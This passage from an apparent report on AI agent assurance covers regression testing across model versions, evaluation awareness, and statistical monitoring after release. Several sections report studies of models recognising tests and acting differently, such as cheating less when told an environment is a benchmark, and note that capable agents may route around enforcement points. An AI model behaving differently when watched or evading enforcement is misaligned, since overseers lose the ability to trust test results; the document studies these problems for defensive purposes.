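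| Changed harness or tool | Proofs about rules whose inputs keep the same meaning | Behavioural tests, and the check that every action passes the enforcement point |
| New kinds of task | Enforcement of the existing rules | Violation rates, monitor calibration, and the match between policy and intention |
| Attackers who learn | Policy analysis and enforcement tests | Red teaming, and the monitor's miss rate under attack |

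One exception is when a language model writes the policies, because a new version of that model may write different ones, and someone then has to repeat the analysis. Another is that a more capable agent may get around the enforcement point by a route the engineers overlooked. That route existed before, so the old evidence was already wrong, but the weaker agent never exposed the error.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, ten weeks after the release of version 5.1. At that pace, a company that always used the newest model would have to repeat its behavioural tests about five times a year. With 3,000 runs each time and Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 a run, this would cost roughly $75,000 to $225,000 a year. The company could save money by staying with an older version for as long as the provider offers it.

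Even test results published on the day a model is released may come from an earlier version. METR (2026) published its findings on the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 on release day, but had recorded them on 23 September from an early snapshot.

An improvement on one test doesn't show that a new model version is better on others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did at least about as well as its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on every reported prompt-injection test. But when tested as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Regression tests therefore need to cover each kind of failure the assurance case addresses.

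### Evaluation awareness

Even a recent behavioural test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, saying so in written reasoning, and acting on it, and only the last of these distorts the result.

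In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live system. The researchers scored each record by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

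When a random test record was compared with a random record of real use, the test record scored higher 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues consider these results an upper bound on what the models would notice without being asked, assuming the models answered honestly.

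The evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got better safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior.

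Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Two posts on LessWrong, an online forum, suggest that the problem is growing in Anthropic's newest models. In one, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative. It used one environment and an unusually obvious cue, so a model may react less to the subtler signs in an ordinary test.

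The other post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), discusses Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. They judged that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a significant choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results.

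A simple calculation shows how much evidence a test could lose. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and suppose that it never oversteps in those runs. Only the remaining n(1 − r) runs are evidence about real use, so a clean test gives an upper limit of

3 / [n(1 − r)]

If the invoice assistant recognises 90% of 3,000 runs as tests, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the test places no limit on its behaviour in real use. The tester doesn't know what share of runs it recognises, and the unrecognised runs may not be typical.

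*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Looking for remarks about being tested isn't enough, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined models with public weights in scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave, and found that most almost never mentioned a test. The models' internal awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the setting was. Testers might therefore do better to base scenarios on jobs that users have actually assigned than to add convincing detail to an odd request.

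Testers with access to a model's internals can also try to make it behave during a test as it does in deployment, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that this worked on a model trained to behave differently in tests. A company that rents its model usually can't do this, but it can observe how the agent behaves in real use.

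### Monitoring after release with confidence sequences

The upper limits from fixed-size tests are valid for a single check at a time chosen in advance, but a company monitoring a working agent will want to check every day. If it calculates a new 95% limit each time, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and over a long enough period at least one almost certainly will be.

A confidence sequence avoids this. It gives a limit after every run, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is ever too low. For x violations in n runs, one standard version takes the highest violation rate v at which

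(n + 1) × P(x) = 0.05

where P(x) is the binomial probability of exactly x violations at rate v. If there were no violations, the upper limit is

u = 1 − [0.05 / (n + 1)]^(1/n)

A betting argument explains why this works. Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against the claim that the violation rate is v. After n runs, the gambler has 1 / [(n + 1) × P(x)] euros. After one run, for example, this is 1/(2v) if there was a violation and 1/[2(1 − v)] if there wasn't. If v is the true rate, the average of these two amounts, weighted by their probabilities, is

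v × 1/(2v) + (1 − v) × 1/[2(1 − v)] = 1

So the bet is fair and stays fair on later runs. In a fair game, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever turning €1 into €20. The confidence sequence rules out the rates at which the gambler would have reached €20.

The table compares the limits after runs without a violation. Its last column uses a formula that Mohandas gives for continuous checking.

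| Runs without a violation | One planned check | Confidence sequence | Mohandas's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.37% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.015% | 0.57% |

Mohandas's formula is much looser because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% violation rate would produce, and rare violations produce far less.

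Suppose the invoice assistant does 10,000 runs a day, and reviewers label 100 of them chosen at random. If they find no violations in 100 days, they have labeled 10,000 runs, and the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.12%. The company can check this limit every evening, but it is about four times as high as the limit from one planned check. One violation would have raised the 0.12% limit to 0.15%. The same calculation can also trigger an alarm, because eight violations in the first 1,000 labeled runs would rule out a rate as low as 0.1%.

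The calculation is simple, but it needs good records and careful labeling:

- The log should contain every tool call, its result, whether the action took effect, and the versions of the model, harness, tools and policy.
- The company has to select runs without regard to how they ended. A sample of complaints would probably overstate the violation rate and miss violations that nobody noticed.
- Reviewers need the user's instruction, and sometimes have to ask the user what it meant.
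- If reviewers can't decide whether a run contains a violation, they should count it as one. Leaving such runs out could make the limit too low.

If reviewers catch only 80% of violations, the limit rises from 0.12% to 0.15%.

This confidence sequence assumes a constant violation rate, so the count should start again after every known change. If a new model version raised the rate to 1% after 10,000 clean labeled runs, the next 100 labeled runs would contain about one violation, and the limit calculated from all 10,100 runs would still be only about 0.15%. Comparing recent runs with older ones can help reveal changes the provider hasn't announced. Monitoring finds a violation only after it has happened, so it can't replace testing before release.

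### What official guidance asks of testers

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says security evaluations need to evolve constantly, as attackers do. It recommends public red-teaming competitions as one source of new attacks. In the competition it analysed with Gray Swan, models with greater general capability were not consistently more resistant to attack, so a company shouldn't assume that a more capable model is safer against hijacking.

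Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the study by Li and colleagues, recommend measuring evaluation awareness alongside every safety evaluation. They also want safety cases to account for the possibility that a model behaved differently because it recognised the test. Neither research recommendation is a government requirement.

Neither publication specifies how many runs a tester needs, what violation rate is acceptable or how often to repeat a test. A company has to set these itself, based on the harm it can tolerate and how often its agent changes.
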